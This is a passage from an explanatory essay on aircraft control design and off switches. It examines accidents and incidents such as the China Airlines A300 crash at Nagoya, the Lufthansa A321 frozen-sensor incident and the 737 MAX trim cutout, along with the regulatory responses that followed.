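The evidence supports correcting both the layout and the crew's procedure, but it gives weaker support to the FAA's judgement that the captain was unqualified, because a slip is little evidence of what a pilot knows. Acting without the first officer is a different kind of failing, which training can address. The FAA did look beyond this captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Delta Probe to Focus on Four Suspected Human Errors* describes an inquiry that also covered a Delta crew's landing at the wrong airport in Kentucky and another's on the wrong runway in Boston.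 Timbo recalls that the airline stopped requiring pilots to carry out such procedures from memory. With a checklist, one pilot can read out each step and watch the other's hand, so the crew has a chance to catch a slip before it takes effect.

The 767's designers had solved the electrical problem, since the EEC switch left the pilot in control of the engines, but the switch's position could still make using it more dangerous than the fault. If, for example, a faulty EEC left alone would stop an engine once in 10,000 cases, and a pilot trying to switch it off would cut the fuel to both engines once in 1,000, the pilot would do better to leave it on. Designers assessing an off switch therefore need to count the harm caused when someone reaches for it and operates the wrong control, as well as the harm the switch prevents.

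### All Nippon Airways, 2011: the door and the rudder

The same kind of error happened later on a Boeing 737-700, with controls that were much more alike. On 6 September 2011, All Nippon Airways Flight 140 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Naha to Tokyo. The captain had gone to the toilet, and the first officer, alone in the cockpit, meant to unlock the door to let him back in but turned the rudder trim control instead. The *rudder* is the hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right, and its trim control sets a lasting deflection.

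The Japan Transport Safety Board found in its 2014 report that the two controls, both on the console between the pilots, were similar in shape, size and operation. The first officer had previously flown the 737-500, which had its door control in a different place, and the investigators thought he had not fully lost the old habit. Weitz had produced the same interference in his experiments by moving handles after people had learned where they were.

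As the rudder pushed the aeroplane to the left, the autopilot used the roll controls to hold the wings level until it could no longer compensate. The aeroplane then rolled left to about 132 degrees, well past vertical, and its nose dropped to 35 degrees below the horizon. It lost about 6,300 feet in half a minute and exceeded its speed and load limits before the first officer regained control. Two cabin attendants had minor injuries. The investigators concluded that the first officer was slow to recognise the situation and that some of his recovery actions were wrong or insufficient.

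The 767's engines went quiet at once, so the Delta crew knew that something was badly wrong. On the 737, the autopilot's corrections hid the error while the first officer waited for a door to open. An automatic function that compensates for a wrong control input can therefore make the operator slower to notice the mistake.

The board asked the airline to tighten its rules for periods when one pilot is alone and to train crews to recover from upsets at high altitude, including with a stall warning sounding. It also recommended that the FAA have Boeing study ways to make the two controls less alike, such as a larger cylindrical trim knob. Changing the shape suits this case better than it would have suited the 767, because the 737's two controls were so hard to tell apart by touch.

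### Fuel-switch locks and Air India Flight 171

Fuel control switches are also central to the inquiry into Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Investigators have not described the accident as a confusion of controls. According to AVweb's (2026) summary of their preliminary report, both switches moved from run to cutoff about one second apart, seconds after take-off, and later moved back to run. One engine began to recover, and the other relit but did not recover in time. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other about the cutoff, and the other denies doing it. A lock normally prevents such a switch from moving unless a pilot lifts it first. In 2018 the FAA warned that some 737 operators had found switches installed with the lock disengaged, which would remove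 that protection, but it did not consider this an unsafe condition that required a mandatory order. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections before the crash, and later checks of its 787s and 737s found no problems. In July 2026 the Indian government said that tests of a fuel control switch and its lock had found no abnormality, and that the complete thrust control module was still being examined. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) presents the switch as the crashed aircraft's, but the regulator ordered the tests after a grounding in February 2026, so the switch may have come from another aircraft. According to the Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026), the government later told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly finished. Investigators had not yet published a final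 report, and the preliminary one did not establish why the switches moved.

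## Airbus A300, Nagoya 1994: pushing against an autopilot that stayed on

The Airbus A300-600R had a working autopilot off button on each control wheel. On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 pushed against the autopilot for half a minute on the approach to Nagoya before pressing the button. By then the autopilot had moved the stabiliser almost as far nose-up as it would go. The aeroplane stalled and crashed next to the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

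### The last 100 seconds

The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the flight from its two recorders. The first officer was flying by hand and the captain was monitoring him. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer triggered the go-around lever, which increases thrust and sets the guidance system to climb away. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot operates it with the same finger movement used to grip the knob. The first officer may have meant to press the button that disconnects the automatic thrust, a substitution error, or he may have caught the lever while adjusting the power.

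The captain noticed and told him to "disengage it". A few seconds later, one of them engaged both autopilots, probably to help get back down to the normal approach path. Neither pilot mentioned this on the recording, and the Commission could not determine who did it. The flight director, which displays steering guidance to the pilots, was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots also engaged in that mode and commanded a climb.

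| Local time | Event | Stabiliser, nose-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | The first officer triggers the go-around lever | 5.3° |
| 20:14:18 | Both autopilots engage at about 1,040 feet while he pushes the column forward | 5.3° |
| About 20:14:36 | The stabiliser nears its limit, with the elevator 8.5° nose-down | 12.3° |
| 20:14:49 | The first officer disengages both autopilots at about 700 feet | 12.3° |
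| 20:14:57 | A stall-protection function adds full thrust at about 570 feet | 12.3° |
| 20:15:03 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward | 12.3° |
| 20:15:11 | He gives up the landing and adds thrust again | 12.3° |
| 20:15:31 | The stalled aeroplane reaches about 1,730 feet and starts to dive | 7.4° |
| 20:15:45 | It hits the ground | |

Two seconds after disengaging the autopilots, the first officer told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. The increase in thrust that followed made this worse, because the A300's engines hang below the wing, so more thrust pushes the nose up. With the stabiliser so far out of trim, pushing the column fully forward could not stop the nose from rising. It reached almost 53 degrees above the horizon, and the airspeed fell below 75 knots.

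### Why the push left the autopilot on

Each autopilot motor drove its control surface through a torque limiter, a coupling that disconnects the motor when a pilot pushes hard enough. In landing and go-around modes, a nose-down push of about 20 kilograms (44 pounds) gave the pilot direct control of the elevator, but the autopilot stayed engaged and resumed control of the elevator as soon as the pilot eased off. In the other modes, a push of about 15 kilograms disengaged the autopilot.

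Pushing the column did not cancel the autopilot's trim commands, which reached the stabiliser through a different computer. The autopilot also blocked the pilots' electric trim switches while it was on. During the push, the cockpit recorder three times picked up a sound that investigators took to be the trim switch, but the switch had no effect.

In the switch model, the pilot therefore controlled the elevator (h = 1, a = 0) and the autopilot controlled the stabiliser (h = 0, a = 1). By the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's figures, from when the autopilots engaged until the stabiliser reached 12.3 degrees, the first officer added 5 degrees of nose-down elevator and the autopilot added 7 degrees of nose-up stabiliser, which has more effect per degree than the elevator.

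Airbus's crew manual described the override as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour. If the autopilot suddenly pitched the aeroplane up or down, a pilot could force the elevator back without first finding a button. The autopilot was probably kept engaged in landing and go-around modes to prevent accidental disengagement. During an automatic landing in fog, a nudge that switched it off could leave nobody flying the aeroplane a few seconds from the ground.

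This reasoning suits a fault in the elevator motor, where the pilot needs to overpower the autopilot briefly and then switch it off. At Nagoya, the autopilot was working correctly in a mode the pilots did not want, so it kept trimming towards a climb for as long as the first officer pushed against it.

### How the opposing trim builds up

The hypothetical tail from the first section shows why such a struggle is hard to notice. Moving its elevator one degree has half the effect of moving its stabiliser one degree, and the elevator can travel 15 degrees. Suppose the autopilot moves the stabiliser nose-up at 0.4 degrees per second, about the rate at Nagoya, and the pilot pushes just hard enough to hold the aeroplane level.

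| Seconds of pushing | Stabiliser out of trim | Elevator the pilot holds | Nose-up effect while pushing | Nose-up effect on letting go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2° | 4° | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 4° | 8° | 0 | 4 |
| 15 | 6° | 12° | 0 | 6 |
| 20 | 8° | 15° (full travel) | 0.5 | 8 |

The last two columns give the effect in degrees of stabiliser. For more than 18 seconds, the aeroplane flies level and the pilot seems to be overpowering the autopilot. The only signs of trouble are the growing push on the column and the turning trim wheel. If the pilot lets go after 15 seconds, the whole 6 degrees takes effect at once. On an A300 the result could be worse, because the autopilot would also take back the elevator and use it to climb.

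Disengaging the autopilot stops the build-up but leaves the stabiliser where it is, so the pilot has to keep pushing while trimming back. At the rate the autopilot had used, moving the stabiliser back from 12.3 to 5.3 degrees would have taken 18 seconds, but the first officer had 8 seconds between disengaging the autopilots and the surge of thrust. The captain later used the trim switch only in short bursts, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that he did not know where the stabiliser was.

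A warning sound could have alerted both pilots that the stabiliser was moving. Airbus originally designed the A300-600 to sound a warning whenever the stabiliser kept moving, in both automatic and manual flight. The British aviation authority asked for fewer of these warnings during automatic landings, where they sounded too often. Airbus removed the sound for all flight with the autopilot in command. The pilots still had a position indicator and the striped trim wheels beside their seats, which were outside their normal view in a dark cockpit.

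Another way to prevent the build-up is to stop the trim whenever the pilot pushes or pulls against it, as the control column switches on earlier Boeing 737s do.

### Why the crew kept pushing

The captain read the display correctly and twice told the first officer that he was in go-around mode, but neither man managed to leave it. On the A300, pressing the landing mode button did not cancel go-around mode. The crew first had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance, and the investigators believe they pressed only the landing button. The quickest way out was to press the autopilot's off button.

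The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission gives three possible reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known the autopilots were on, or he may have thought the first officer had cancelled go-around mode. He may also have believed a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot, either because of his experience on the Boeing 747 or because the A300 had a separate function that let pilots help the autopilot capture the approach path by pressing on the controls.

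The manual warned that overriding the autopilot in these two modes could put the aeroplane dangerously out of trim. But it also described the override as a defence against a malfunctioning autopilot, without explaining how to tell when to use it. A pilot whose aeroplane will not descend might reasonably conclude that the autopilot is malfunctioning. Training had probably not made up for this. The first officer's simulator record included a demonstration of autopilot misuse in a go-around, but investigators could not establish what he had practised. The captain's check sheet had no such item.

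The Commission also criticises the first officer for not telling the captain how heavy the column was, and the captain for taking over late. These failings help explain why this flight crashed, but other crews had already struggled against the same trim system.

### Three earlier incidents and a modification left waiting

In March 1985, an A300-600 went badly out of trim after its autopilot changed to altitude hold, the mode that keeps a set height. Airbus then developed the function that disengages the autopilot when a pilot pushes with 15 kilograms of force, and the French authority approved it in March 1988. The function did not apply in go-around mode or in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. The next two incidents, with an older A300 at Helsinki in January 1989 and an A310 at Moscow in February 1991, both involved go-around mode.

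Airbus issued a service bulletin on 24 June 1993 that extended the disengagement function to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus rated the change "Recommended", one level below "Mandatory". China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the accident, so the airline had not modified any of them.

The airline's earlier repair record suggests that this plan would have been slow in any case. The airline had 18 computers, two in each of its six aeroplanes of the type and six spares. It had sent 12 computers for repair across 1991 and 1992. At that rate, modifying all 18 would have taken three years, even if no computer failed twice.

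The Commission believes the modification would have prevented the loss of trim. The forces and heights support this, because the first officer needed about 20 kilograms of force to override the autopilot, more than the 15 that would have disengaged it, and the autopilots were on only above 400 feet, where the modification would have worked. The Commission also holds Airbus and the French authority partly responsible for the delay in making the modification, because Airbus had not clearly explained the incidents to airlines and the authority had not ordered the work.

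After the crash, Taiwan's aviation authority told China Airlines on 3 May 1994 to modify its computers promptly, and the airline finished by 7 September. France ordered the modification in August and gave operators 24 months. The United States required it from 2 November, with a 60-day limit.

Under these orders, the autopilot still stayed engaged when a pilot pushed against it below 400 feet. An aeroplane approaching at 140 knots on a normal 3-degree slope takes about 32 seconds to descend 400 feet, and the stabiliser at Nagoya moved almost to its limit in only 18 seconds. The NTSB recommended that the autopilot disconnect at any height and in any mode, and that crews get an effective alert whenever the stabiliser moves. The Commission made similar recommendations in 1996.

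### The US rule on override force

When Flight 140 crashed, US rules already required an autopilot off control on both control wheels. The rule's older text, which Pilotfriend's *Automatic pilot system* reproduces, required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", but it did not cover a pilot who pushed against the autopilot without disengaging it. The FAA (1999) later asked a working group to revise the rule, and the problems it listed to address included interactions between pilot and autopilot that put the aeroplane hazardously out of trim.

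The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the revision. It applies to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so it did not by itself alter A300s already in service. *Flight guidance system*, in the government's online edition of the code (eCFR), shows the text in force in June 2026. Four of its paragraphs are directly relevant to the Nagoya accident.

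| Paragraph | Words of the rule | The A300 at Nagoya |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Quick disengagement controls "must be located on both control wheels (or equivalent)" | It had them |
| (i) | "Means must be provided to indicate the current mode of operation" | It displayed go-around mode, and the captain read it |
| (j) | After disengagement, "a warning (visual and auditory) must be provided to each pilot" | It had warning lights and a distinctive sound |
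| (l) | When a pilot pushes or pulls against it, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" | It ran the stabiliser to near its limit |

Paragraph (l) addresses the design fault most directly. The words "or equivalent" in paragraph (a) extend the requirement to aircraft with sidesticks.

The FAA's advisory circular on approving autopilots gives two ways to satisfy paragraph (l). The autopilot can disengage under significant force, as described earlier, but a gentle bump from a pilot getting into or out of the seat should not trigger this. Alternatively, the autopilot can stay engaged if the manufacturer shows that a long push followed by a sudden release creates no hazard. The A300's original go-around mode would fail that test unless something stopped the trim.

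The circular also allows manufacturers to reduce the danger with an alert and a crew procedure. This is a weak point because the A300's manual already contained a written caution, which is easy to forget while struggling with the controls. An alert would help more, but stopping the trim removes the hazard even if the crew misses the alert.

The circular also recommends that an autopilot engage in a mode consistent with the flight director's. This would not have helped at Nagoya, because the A300's autopilots already did so. The circular does, however, ask designers to consider whether engaging in that mode could confuse the crew.

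### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 and the unnoticed disengagement

An autopilot that disengages under force can also disengage when nobody wants it to. On 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 broke off an approach to Miami because the light confirming that the nose wheel was down had not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, and while all three were absorbed in the problem, the aeroplane slowly descended into the Everglades. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida*, 99 of the 176 people on board were killed, and two survivors died later.

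According to an account that Code7700 reproduces, a small force on the control wheel could start such a descent. A push or pull released altitude hold but left the autopilot's engagement lever where it was. The autopilot then held the aeroplane's attitude but not its altitude. No disconnect warning appeared. The only signs were that a mode light went out and "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels. One of the two pitch computers released altitude hold at 15 pounds of force and the other at 20, so a push between those values could release it in one but not the other.

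A later summary, the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, attributes the crash to an inadvertent autopilot disconnection that the crew did not notice. The NTSB (1973) emphasized the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes more. The two explanations are compatible, because the autopilot made it easy to lose altitude hold without noticing, and the crew had stopped checking their height.

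The L-1011 accident supports the worry that a light touch can switch off automation, but the missing warning mattered at least as much as the low force. Force on the wheel switched off one mode while the autopilot still appeared to be on. When the A300's autopilot disengaged, by contrast, a red warning light came on in front of each pilot, a message flashed and a loud trumpet call sounded.

| System | Force on the column | Effect |
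|---|---|---|
| L-1011, 1972 | 15 or 20 pounds | Drops altitude hold without a disconnect warning |
| Level the FAA mentions for some types | 25 pounds | Disengages the autopilot with a warning |
| A300-600, go-around above 400 feet after modification | 33 pounds | Disengages the autopilot with a warning |
| A300-600, go-around before modification | 44 pounds nose-down | Moves the elevator but leaves the autopilot on |

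A clear warning makes an accidental autopilot disengagement much less dangerous at cruising altitude, where the crew has time to take over. The warning helps less just above the runway, which is a reason to require more force to disengage the autopilot there, provided that the trim stops while the pilot is pushing.

Under the current rule, paragraph (j) requires a warning when the autopilot disengages, but paragraph (i) requires only an indication when it changes from altitude hold to another mode, as it did on the L-1011. That aircraft had an indication, but the distracted crew missed it. A designer can avoid this problem by making a firm push on the controls disengage the whole autopilot and sound a warning until a pilot silences it.

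## Airbus A321, 2014: switching off sensors to stop a protection function

The Airbus A321 has a protection function that lowers the nose when the wing is close to stalling, even if the pilot is pulling back. The function has no off switch of its own. On 5 November 2014, two frozen sensors triggered it on a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao to Munich. The crew had to hold the nose up by hand for most of an hour, until they stopped the function by switching off one of the units that supplied its data.

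### How the sidestick and the control laws work

On the A320 family, which includes the A321, each pilot has a *sidestick*, a short stick beside the seat that sends electrical signals to computers. The computers move the control surfaces hydraulically, and no cable connects the stick to the elevator. This system is called *fly-by-wire*. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015), lists seven flight control computers in its interim report on the incident. The two that matter most here are the elevator aileron computers, or ELACs.

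A *control law* is the rule the computers use to turn the stick signal into surface movement. Airbus uses three, and the computers switch between them when equipment fails.

| Law | What the stick does in pitch | Protections | Trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a change in flight path | All | Automatic |
| Alternate | Requests a change in flight path | Some | Automatic |
| Direct | Moves the elevator in proportion | None | By hand |

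In normal law, the high angle-of-attack protection has two limits, AlphaProt and the higher AlphaMax. Once the measured angle passes AlphaProt, the pilot uses the stick to command an angle of attack instead of a change in flight path. Releasing the stick commands AlphaProt, and pulling it fully back commands AlphaMax, the highest angle the pilot can command. Both limits fall as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

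Three vanes measure the angle of attack. Each feeds its own *air data reference* unit (ADR), which also calculates airspeed and altitude. Each ADR has an off button on the overhead panel.

### The descent and the search for a remedy

The flight number was LH1829, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The BFU reconstructed the events from the flight recorders.

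| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:48 | The A321 takes off from Bilbao with 109 people on board |
| 07:56–07:57 | Sensors 1 and 2 freeze at about 19,500 feet |
| 08:03:52 | The co-pilot disengages the autopilot just below 31,000 feet |
| About 08:04:37 | The captain takes over in a descent of about 4,000 feet per minute |
| 08:04:54 | The ELACs reject ADR 3, which has the working sensor |
| 08:05:20 | The aeroplane is level at 27,000 feet, with the stick two-thirds back |
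| 08:11 | The aeroplane automatically sends the three sensor readings to the airline's technicians |
| 08:36 | The crew switch off ADR 3, see no change and switch it on again |
| 08:52 | The technicians suggest that sensors 1 and 2 are frozen |
| 08:59 | The crew switch off ADR 2 and no longer have to pull back |
| 09:49 | The aeroplane lands in Munich |

The captain saw the first sign of trouble on the speed display, where the band marking the protection's limit was rising unusually fast. The aeroplane seemed to be getting too slow, so the co-pilot reduced the climb from 800 to 500 feet per minute to let it accelerate. This would have been sensible if the display had been right, but with the sensors frozen, accelerating made things worse because a higher Mach number lowers AlphaProt.

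The co-pilot then disengaged the autopilot, which set off the protection. In manual flight, the protection activates when the angle of attack reaches AlphaProt, which was 4.2 degrees at that moment, and the computers were using a frozen value of 4.5 degrees. With the autopilot on, the protection would not have activated until the angle was one degree above AlphaProt, at 5.2 degrees. Leaving the autopilot on would only have postponed the problem, because AlphaProt would have fallen further as the aeroplane accelerated.

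The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, but the nose dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below. The captain then pulled fully back, and the aeroplane levelled off after losing about 4,000 feet. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* states in its summary that the crew could not stop the protection with normal stick inputs until they had deactivated two ADRs. According to the BFU, however, the captain's full pull stopped the descent, and the crew switched off only ADR 2 to end the protection.

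They still had to hold the stick more than halfway back. The protection had stored the trim position at the moment it activated and blocked any trim further nose-up than that, so they could not use trim to relieve the load. The autopilot would not engage, and the crew's handbook had no procedure for the situation. Resetting two other flight control computers one after the other did not help.

### Why pulling back had so little effect

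Normally, the protection stops lowering the nose once the measured angle of attack has dropped to the requested one, but a frozen sensor keeps giving the same reading however far the nose drops. The descent also increases the Mach number, which lowers AlphaProt and makes the computers lower the nose further.

A simplified calculation shows how much stick the pilot needs. Let s be the stick position, from 0 for released to 1 for fully back, and suppose that the requested angle rises evenly from AlphaProt to AlphaMax. The computers stop lowering the nose when the requested angle equals the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees:

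s = (4.5 − AlphaProt) / (AlphaMax − AlphaProt)

When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees, 1.6 above AlphaProt. If that gap stays the same as the Mach number rises, the results are:

| AlphaProt | AlphaMax | Back stick needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2° | 5.8° | 19% |
| 3.8° | 5.4° | 44% |
| 3.4° | 5.0° | 69% |
| 2.9° | 4.5° | 100% |
| 2.5° | 4.1° | More than the stick can give |

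The third row is close to the two-thirds pull that the crew held at Mach 0.79. The calculation leaves out the time the aeroplane takes to respond, so it cannot reproduce the first seconds of the descent. It does show that once AlphaMax falls below the frozen reading, which the computers treat as the wing's current angle, even a full pull commands a smaller angle than that reading, so the computers keep lowering the nose.

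### How two frozen sensors outvoted the working one

Three sensors guard against one bad reading, whereas the 737 MAX function of 2018 used one sensor at a time. The ELACs compare each reading with the mean of all three and reject an ADR whose reading is too far from it. If two sensors freeze at the same angle, the computers reject the working one first, because its reading is always twice as far from the mean as theirs. For example, if two sensors are frozen at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the mean is 3.5, so the working sensor is 2 degrees away from it and each frozen one is only 1 degree away.

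The computers have a similar weakness with airspeed. A text apparently from an Airbus manual, posted on a pilots' forum as *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, warns that if two wrong speeds drift together, the computers cannot reject them and will discard the correct one.

The vote also misled the people looking for the fault, because the aeroplane's maintenance system showed a failure message for sensor 3, the only one that worked. The technicians suggested reading out the three angles and, if necessary, switching off ADR 3. That changed nothing, because the computers were already ignoring it. The technicians had received the readings at 08:11 but did not tell the crew until 08:52 that the other two sensors might be frozen. They first advised switching off ADRs 1 and 2, then added that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough.

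### What switching off ADR 2 changed

With ADR 3 rejected and ADR 2 off, the ELACs had one usable ADR left, so they changed to alternate law, as designed. Alternate law does not include the high angle-of-attack protection. The stick's signal to the elevator did not depend on the angle-of-attack readings, so the stick kept working, and the pilots could again use it to command a change in flight path. Sensor 1 was still frozen, but the protection no longer used its reading.

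In the switch model, the crew had set a to 0 by removing the protection's inputs and left e and h at 1. This was a selective cutout, even though the aeroplane had no switch for it. Switching off all the flight control computers would also have stopped the protection, but it would have been a common cutout, leaving the pilots with only the trim wheel and the rudder pedals.

In alternate law, computers still interpret the stick, so the crew did not regain direct control in the strict sense. The computers also no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the wing or banking too steeply, so the crew lost more than the faulty protection. On the A320 family, lowering the landing gear in alternate law normally brings in direct law for pitch, and the pilot then has to trim by hand before landing. Switching off ADR 2 also removes speed and altitude from the co-pilot's display until the crew select another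 source. On this flight, the autopilot and automatic trim came back, and the crew used the remaining time to learn how the aeroplane now behaved and to prepare the landing.

Removing inputs is a poor way to turn off a function if the operator has to work out how during an emergency. The operator must know which inputs the function uses, which of them the computers still accept, and what the function does without them. The Lufthansa crew needed people on the ground to work this out, and they had 27,000 feet of altitude and plenty of fuel while they waited.

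### A procedure that airlines had already removed

Airbus had published almost the same remedy two years earlier. *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012), from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors froze in a climb and the protection activated. EASA suspected the cone-shaped plates on which the sensors were mounted and ordered an emergency procedure for A320-family aeroplanes with similar plates. Airbus' *Temporary Revision TR286 issue 1.0* (2012) contains the instruction "Keep one ADR ON. Turn OFF two ADRs."

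The directive required airlines to remove the procedure from an aeroplane's manual once they had replaced its plates with flat ones. EASA had therefore based the remedy on one suspected cause, although two sensors could freeze at the same angle for other reasons. The Lufthansa A321 had sensors from a different maker, and investigators found no damage or contamination in them that would explain the blockage. The FAA attributes the blockage to water freezing under part of the vane.

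After the Lufthansa incident, the procedure returned for the whole A320 family, whatever sensors an aeroplane had. EASA's *2014-0266-E* (2014) came out on 9 December, 34 days after the flight, and took effect two days later. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) reproduces the procedure, which tells crews to switch off two ADRs in any of three situations:

- The nose keeps dropping despite a backward pull, and the speed is above the lowest that the crew may select.
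- The red AlphaMax strip completely covers the AlphaProt strip in steady, level flight.
- The AlphaProt strip jumps by more than 30 knots in a manoeuvre with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted.

In the last two situations, a crew can act before the nose drops. The Lufthansa captain saw the strip rise quickly during a turn with the autopilot on, so this procedure might have prevented the descent.

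Switching off two ADRs also means the crew do not have to make the diagnosis that took the technicians 41 minutes. They can switch off any two, because the aeroplane cannot stay in normal law with only one ADR. However, the ADR they leave on may have a frozen sensor. The procedure warns that the strip marking the stall-warning speed may be wrong, and AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) mentions a remaining risk of erroneous stall warnings. The crew also normally lose the autopilot when only one ADR is on.

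Later rules dealt with the sensors and the software. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) ordered airlines to replace two makes of sensor that seemed more vulnerable to bad weather, within 7 months on the A318 and A321 and 22 months on the A319 and A320. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) required new ELAC software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The FAA estimated that the software change would cost $7,485 per aeroplane, compared with $85 for inserting the procedure in the manual. Under EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), airlines may remove the procedure once an aeroplane has both approved sensors and new enough software. This condition is better than the 2012 one because the software is meant to detect blocked sensors whatever blocked them.

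### The red button on the sidestick

Each Airbus sidestick has a red button under the pilot's thumb. A short press disengages the autopilot, and a second press silences the warning. Holding the button down gives that stick priority and disconnects the other pilot's. If the pilot holds it for about 40 seconds, the other stick stays disconnected after the button is released, until either pilot presses their button. If both pilots move their sticks and neither presses the button, the computers add the two signals, up to the maximum signal from one stick.

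The sidestick takeover button removes commands from the autopilot and the other pilot. It does not affect the angle-of-attack protection, which changes what the pilot can command with the remaining stick. A pilot who held the button throughout the Lufthansa descent would have had the only active stick, but still could not have overridden the protection with it.

Giving the button both functions helps a pilot who needs to take over but may not know whether the unwanted command comes from the autopilot or the other pilot. The pilot can stop either by pressing the same button, without changing grip. This matters more with sidesticks than with control columns, because Airbus sidesticks do not move together and a pilot cannot feel what the other is doing.

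The risk is that a pilot under stress may press the button briefly instead of holding it, and so lose priority on letting go. Pilots use a short press or two to disengage the autopilot on most flights, but rarely need to take priority from a colleague. The two pilots can also take priority from each other in turn. On Air France Flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, one pilot announced that he was taking control and took priority, and the other took it back almost immediately without saying so.

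An off switch should ideally do only one thing, but combining these two functions is easier to defend than most combinations. Both leave the pilot's own stick in command, so confusing them is much less dangerous than confusing an engine-computer button with a fuel cutoff. Pilots still need to hand over control clearly and aloud, because the button does not determine which of them should be flying.

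### Should the protection have its own off switch?

The main reason not to give pilots a way to switch off the protection is that they sometimes pull back on the stick when they should not. The pilots of Flight 447 lost the protection after their airspeed readings failed, and one of them held the nose up until the aeroplane stalled. All 228 people on board died. The French accident investigation agency's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (BEA, 2014) describes an Air France A321 whose crew did not notice their speed falling on an approach to Paris in 2012. The protection activated, and the aeroplane was undamaged.

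A pilot may also struggle to tell a correct activation from a false one, because in both cases the nose drops while the stick is back. Suppose the protection activates correctly 200 times for every false activation, and wrongly switching it off is as dangerous as leaving a false activation running. An off switch would then do more harm than good if pilots used it in more than 1 in 200 correct activations, even if they also used it in every false one. The real ratio is unknown, and pilots would recover from many near-stalls without help, but an easy-to-use switch would need a clear rule for when to use it.

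Frozen sensors can also leave the aircraft unprotected against a stall. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that in 2008, ice blocked the sensors of an A320 near Perpignan, and the crew, unaware of the blockage, stalled the aircraft during low-speed checks. All seven people on board were killed. An off switch would not have helped, and better detection of blocked sensors is the more valuable improvement because it addresses both this danger and false activation.

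Detection can still fail, and the Lufthansa crew held the stick back for 54 minutes because nobody on board knew which buttons would let them release it. If the frozen reading had exceeded AlphaMax, even pulling the stick fully back would not have stopped the descent. The danger is greatest at high Mach numbers, where AlphaProt is low, so a crew would usually have some height to spare. But at 4,000 feet per minute, an aircraft would lose 27,000 feet in less than seven minutes, and the descent could steepen.

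A labelled switch could select alternate law without removing any air data. The Boeing 777, also fly-by-wire, has a guarded overhead switch that disconnects its primary flight computers and leaves the pilots with a direct mode. On the Airbus, such a switch would need a guard, a position away from the ADR buttons, and the speed check from the 2014 procedure as a condition for use.

From December 2014, the manual for every A320-family crew included a procedure for turning the protection off with two buttons. This made the argument that a switch would give pilots too much power much weaker, because a labelled switch would have given them the same power while leaving them all their speed and altitude readings.

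## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: a cutout that also removed the pilots' electric trim

The pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX could stop a faulty automatic trim function with either of two cutout switches on the aisle stand, the console between their seats. Each switch cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, so it also disabled the trim switches under the pilots' thumbs. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air crew did not use the cutout switches and crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them but could not turn the hand wheel, the only remaining way to move the stabiliser. They restored the power, and the automatic function trimmed the aeroplane into a dive that killed all 157 people on board.

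### The paths to the stabiliser

A single electric motor turns the long screw that sets the stabiliser's angle. Several kinds of electric command reach the motor, and a hand wheel on each side of the aisle stand turns the same screw through cables. Pilots read the angle on a scale from 0 units, fully nose-down, to about 17, and each unit is one degree. The Ethiopian crew took off at 5.6 units.

| Path | What it does | What overrides or stops it |
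|---|---|---|
| Hand wheels | Turn the screw by hand | Nothing electrical |
| Thumb switches on both control wheels | Run the motor either way | Hand wheels, column switches, cutout switches |
| Autopilot | Trims while engaged | Thumb switches (which also disengage it), column switches, cutout switches, hand wheels |
| Speed trim | Trims in manual flight to help hold the speed | Thumb switches, column switches, cutout switches, hand wheels |
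| MCAS | Trims nose-down in manual flight when the sensed angle of attack is high | Thumb switches while a pilot presses them, cutout switches, hand wheels |

The column switches stop electric trim that opposes the pilot's pull or push. Pulling the column well back, for example, blocks nose-down trim. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, traced these circuits and their order of priority on his blog, Satcom Guru. He worked partly from diagrams he found online and warns that his analysis may contain errors.

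The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was new on the MAX. At high angles of attack with the flaps up, the nose tended to rise too readily and the control column did not get heavy enough as the pilot pulled back. MCAS trimmed the nose down to correct both problems. On each flight, one flight control computer ran MCAS using only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

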